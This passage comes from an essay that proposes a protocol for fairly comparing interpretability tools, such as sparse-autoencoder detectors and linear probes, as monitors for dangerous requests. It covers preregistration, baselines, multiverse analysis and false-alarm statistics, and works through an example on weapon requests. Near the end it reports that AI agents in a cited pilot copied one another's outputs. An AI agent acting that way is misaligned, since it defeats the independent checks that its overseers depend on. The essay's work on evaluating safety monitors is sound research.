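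The closest precedent is *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a 32-item checklist for research that uses a machine-learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Under its first item, researchers name the population their claim covers and explain why they chose it. The checklist formally excludes papers that only aim to improve a method, as most papers on new SAE designs do. But the first item is well suited to a claim that a detector will catch dangerous requests, because that claim covers future conversations as well as a benchmark.

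The second step is a form of preregistration, in which researchers record their question, metric and analysis in a time-stamped document before they see any results. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) proposes a two-step version for machine learning and says that researchers in the field rarely declare their pipeline in advance. Researchers who tried this version seemed to think more critically about their designs but struggled to turn a broad goal into exact specifications ahead of time.

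Splitting the plan into two documents makes this easier. The first could list the decision, the main metric, the acceptable alternatives, the baselines and the tuning budgets. The second, written after tuning but before the test, would record the final settings.

Preregistration is already possible in interpretability. For the study of shortcuts in fuzzing tests, Chen wrote decision rules for two sets of follow-up experiments before running them, then added the outcomes without editing the rules, and listed the analyses that were not preregistered.

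The baselines Barez and colleagues suggest are random directions, the directions along which activations vary most, single neurons and, where labels exist, supervised probes. A monitor should also be compared with a language model that only reads the conversation. For SAEs, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* provides ready-made random controls. If the company already has detectors, it should also check whether the new tool does better than the one it would otherwise choose, as Kantamneni and colleagues did for SAE probes.

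### Reporting and tuning

For years, conferences have required authors to report parts of steps 4 and 5. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes a checklist that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required all authors to complete for its 2019 meeting. Its items included how they had split their data, which ranges of settings they had searched and whether they had defined their error bars. NeurIPS (2021) later reused some of its wording in a broader checklist that also covers ethics. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, for papers on language processing, builds on that broader checklist and on work by Dodge and colleagues.

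The evidence that such checklists improve research is weak. The share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019, but the conference also introduced a policy on sharing code that year. About a third of reviewers found the checklist answers useful, and Pineau and colleagues report no conclusive evidence of better papers.

Authors can also answer "yes" too easily. Reviewers confirmed that code was present in only 71.5% of the submissions whose authors reported including it. Of all submissions, 87% were supposed to define their metrics clearly, but 36% marked error bars as not applicable, even though only 9% were mainly theoretical.

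A comparison of safety tools should therefore report, for each method, the number of configurations tried, the compute used, the hours people spent on tuning, and the expected best score at each budget, calculated with Dodge and colleagues' formula. NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* also requires authors to print the validation score beside every test score. This is useful because a method whose score drops much more than its rival's between the two has probably overfitted the validation data.

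Splitting a file at random is not enough to keep the test data separate. Kapoor and colleagues explain that in medical research, all samples from one patient should go into the same part of the data. For a monitor, all conversations from one user should likewise stay together, as should all rewordings of one harmful prompt. Otherwise, the monitor could do well on the test by recognising a prompt it has already seen.

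### Counting how often a ranking survives

Steps 6 and 7 produce an average gap and an estimate of its noise. For autointerpretability scores, the Stability Check by van der Ben and colleagues can be part of step 6. But even a careful, preregistered comparison gives the result for only one combination of choices, as *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out. Other combinations might have been just as reasonable.

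In specification-curve analysis, a form of multiverse analysis, researchers list every combination of analysis choices they can justify, run them all, and plot the results in order of size with the choices marked underneath. They can then test whether the results as a whole could have arisen by chance. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) applied such an analysis to a published study and found that only a few combinations led to a similar outcome. None of the combinations with time periods of 7 or 15 days led to the same conclusions.

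Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, used the approach on a dispute about two optimizers, SGD with momentum and Adam. They trained an image classifier with each, at 96 combinations of learning rate and a small numerical constant in Adam. SGD did better over a wide range of learning rates, and Adam did better at low rates and possibly at very high ones. The learning rate explained almost all of the variation in the performance gap between them. This finding is more useful than a single winner because it shows readers which setting to check in any other paper on the subject.

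A basic summary for two interpretability tools, A and B, counts the combinations in which A leads by more than the minimum reliable difference, those in which B does, and the ties. These counts alone can mislead. For example, if A wins on every kind of text except chat logs, it can win most combinations and still be the wrong choice for a company that monitors chats. *IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes between reading a multiverse for its estimates and reading it for the choices behind them. According to the paper, scholars tend to favour the second, but the usual plots make it difficult. A comparison should therefore also name the choices that reverse the ranking.

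Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warn that a multiverse analysis, which runs every combination of the listed choices, works only if the alternatives are equally justified. If five decisions each have one good and one bad option, only one of the 32 combinations (3%) is good throughout, and the other 31 can hide a real effect.

A multiverse analysis of interpretability methods should separate tuning from arbitrary choices. If validation data can show which layer or which way of combining tokens suits a probe, researchers should tune that setting and leave its worse values out of the multiverse. The multiverse should include the draw of training texts, the random seed and the choice between two equally suitable datasets. The share of combinations that a method wins is not a probability, because it depends on which alternatives the researchers included.

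### The final test

Authors know their own method better than its rivals and want it to win, which can affect many small decisions even if they are honest. An outsider should therefore run the final test on data the authors have never seen, as with MIB's private test set. The organisers should also limit the number of submissions so that no team can tune on the test data.

Outsiders need the authors' help, however. Pineau and colleagues cite an attempt to replicate 255 papers that succeeded for 85% of those whose authors assisted and 4% of those whose authors didn't respond. Part of this difference may be because authors with sound results are more willing to help. A reasonable rule is to let authors answer questions about running their method but not change its settings once the test begins. They should also hand over code and data at the start. Kapoor and colleagues describe a review of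 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had promised data on request but, in 93% of cases, did not provide it.

### One false alarm per 1,000 conversations

Suppose a company's models handle 20,000 conversations a day and its reviewers have time for 20 false alarms a day, so the monitor may flag at most one harmless conversation in 1,000. The company compares a linear probe with a detector that uses 16 SAE latents. The main metric is recall on weapon requests, and only detectors that stay within the false-alarm limit qualify. Each method gets 20 configurations and the same labelled examples.

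How many harmless conversations does the company need in order to check the limit? If a detector's true false-alarm rate is p, the chance that it raises no alarm in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 0.1% or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when p = 0.001:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

After zero alarms in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. The bound is therefore 0.1% after zero alarms in 3,000 harmless conversations, but 1% after zero in 300, which would allow 200 false alarms a day. A single alarm in 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.16%, so a test of this size can establish a 0.1% bound only if it produces no alarms.

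The rule assumes that the conversations are a random sample of real traffic and that the company did not use them to choose the detector. Suppose the company had instead tried its 20 configurations on these 3,000 conversations, and each had a true rate of exactly 0.1%. If their alarms were independent, the chance that at least one configuration raised no alarms would be 64%.

Requiring zero alarms also rejects many good detectors. A larger test can allow a few alarms and still bound the rate at 0.1%:

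| Harmless conversations | Most alarms allowed | Chance that a detector with a true rate of 0.02% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 55% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 95% |

The company chooses 10,000 and writes this number into its plan. Adding conversations after a failed test until the detector passes would make the bound too optimistic.

### When the detectors swap places

The company tests both detectors on three models: its current model, a smaller one it also offers, and the one it plans to release next. An outside team measures recall on 500 weapon requests and averages it over five training runs. The team counts false alarms for the first run, which the company said in advance it would use.

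| Model | False alarms in 10,000 (probe, SAE) | Probe recall | SAE recall | SAE minus probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 2, 3 | 0.81 | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| Small | 1, 2 | 0.64 | 0.75 | +0.11 |
| Next | 3, 2 | 0.78 | 0.70 | −0.08 |

Both detectors qualify on all three models, and on each they also beat a random control (0.52 at best) and a small classifier that reads only the text (0.60 at best).

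Recall varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, so with five runs per method the minimum reliable difference is 1.46 × 0.03, or about 0.044. The 500 requests are also only a sample, which adds a margin of about 0.04 if the detectors disagree on a fifth of them. The two sources of error are independent, so the combined margin is the square root of 0.044² + 0.04², or about 0.06. All three gaps exceed this margin, so noise does not explain the swap.

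Which detector the company should use depends on the decision it named at the start. If it needs a monitor only for the current model, it should use the probe, and the result on the small model doesn't matter. If it can run a different detector on each model, it should use the probe on the current one and the SAE on the small one.

If the company wants one detector for both models, its choice depends on how it combines the two results. Suppose 90% of weapon requests go to the current model. The probe would then catch 79% of them (0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.64), and the SAE 72%. But people who want help with a weapon may move to whichever model the company monitors less well. The company might therefore compare each detector's worst result, which favors the SAE by 72% to 64%. Both rules are defensible, so the company has to choose between them before it sees the table.

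The results don't show which method is better in general, because the average gap over the three models is −0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to +0.26. The company also can't assume that the same detector will perform best on a later model, so it should repeat the test for each release.

The outside team also runs step 8. It uses every combination of two sources of weapon requests, three draws of training examples, and two ways of handling borderline requests, such as questions about the history of explosives (counting them as harmful or leaving them out). This gives 12 combinations per model.

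| Model | Probe ahead | Tie | SAE ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Small | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Next | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Pooling the rows would show the probe ahead in 20 of 36 combinations and hide the pattern on the small model, where the SAE leads in all six combinations that count borderline requests but in only one of the six that leave them out. The SAE's advantage there comes mostly from catching borderline requests. The company should have decided in step 1, as a matter of policy, whether it wants to catch these. If it does, it has good reason to use the SAE on the small model. Otherwise, it can use the probe everywhere, since the probe roughly ties on the small model and wins on the others.

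### Objections

The obvious objection is the computing time required. Training one of the SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* took about 12 hours on one A100 graphics card, so five runs on each of three models of similar size would take about 180 hours. Most laboratories could manage that, but the time required rises quickly with model size.

Several of the other steps take less work than they seem to. Many combinations in step 8 only require scoring the same detectors again. Researchers can also run a random sample of the combinations, and fifty are enough to estimate the share that a method wins to within about 14 percentage points, however many combinations there are. The company only needs to read the conversations that a detector flags, not all 10,000, to count false alarms.

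AI agents can do some of the work. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used agents to run 1,755 analyses for ten published studies in management, finance and economics, for tens of dollars per study. One agent listed the reasonable choices, a second rejected invalid ones before any results existed, a third ran the remaining analyses, and a fourth reviewed the code. Some published conclusions held in every valid analysis, while others held in none. Five of the ten papers explicitly claimed that a result was robust when the data did not support that claim.

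These analyses reused existing data, so the figure excludes costs such as training an SAE. Gao and Xiao also had to isolate their agents in a pilot study, because in trial runs the agents found and copied one another's outputs. Anyone who uses agents as independent testers would need the same precaution.

Such rules may also discourage exploration. Lan and colleagues think a free-form approach was good for the field when it was new, and much useful work still begins without a hypothesis. While rebuilding part of delphi, an open-source program for scoring latents, Chen discovered that its training and test examples overlapped. Chen could not have planned that analysis in advance, so the report labeled it as not preregistered. Other researchers can do the same. The protocol should apply when someone claims that one tool is better than another or that people can rely on a tool. Applying it to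 every experiment would do more harm than good.

Researchers may also start to optimise for a fixed test. Mueller and colleagues included two tasks in MIB because interpretability researchers had not studied them much. They noted that repeated work on the same tasks can produce gains that hold only on those tasks. The remedy is to keep the procedure fixed and change the test items. The company in the example would collect new conversations for each decision. Scores from different years would no longer be directly comparable, so it would have to rerun the old baseline each time.

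Researchers can end up working to satisfy a checklist instead of comparing tools fairly. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and they recommend keeping guidelines minimal and open to revision. Completing all nine steps can't make up for a test set that looks nothing like real traffic.

No single metric suits every use, but the protocol needs only a main metric for each decision, not one for the whole field. When a decision involves two quantities, the team can set a limit on one and maximise the other, as the company did with false alarms and recall. Barez and colleagues' five qualities suit a general description of a method better, because its readers will have different uses in mind.

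### Matching the effort to the stakes

The standards for a comparison should be stricter when a wrong ranking would do more harm. A wrong ranking matters little to someone exploring a model out of curiosity, but it could lead a company to rely on a monitor that misses a dangerous request. The levels below are a proposal.

| Use of the result | Minimum requirements |
|---|---|
| Exploring a model or forming hypotheses | One simple baseline and a record of what the researchers tried |
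| Claiming in a paper that one method is better | Steps 1 to 8, with several models or a claim limited to the one tested |
| Relying on a tool to monitor a model or approve its release | All nine steps on the company's own model and traffic, repeated for each new model |

The test should also be larger when an error could cause more harm. The 3/n rule works for missed requests as well as false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses at most 1% of weapon requests, the company would need 300 independent examples, and the detector would have to catch all of them. Few companies will have 300 real examples of the rarest and most dangerous kinds of request. They can write or generate more, but the bound then applies only to requests like the ones in the test, and a real attacker may phrase things differently.
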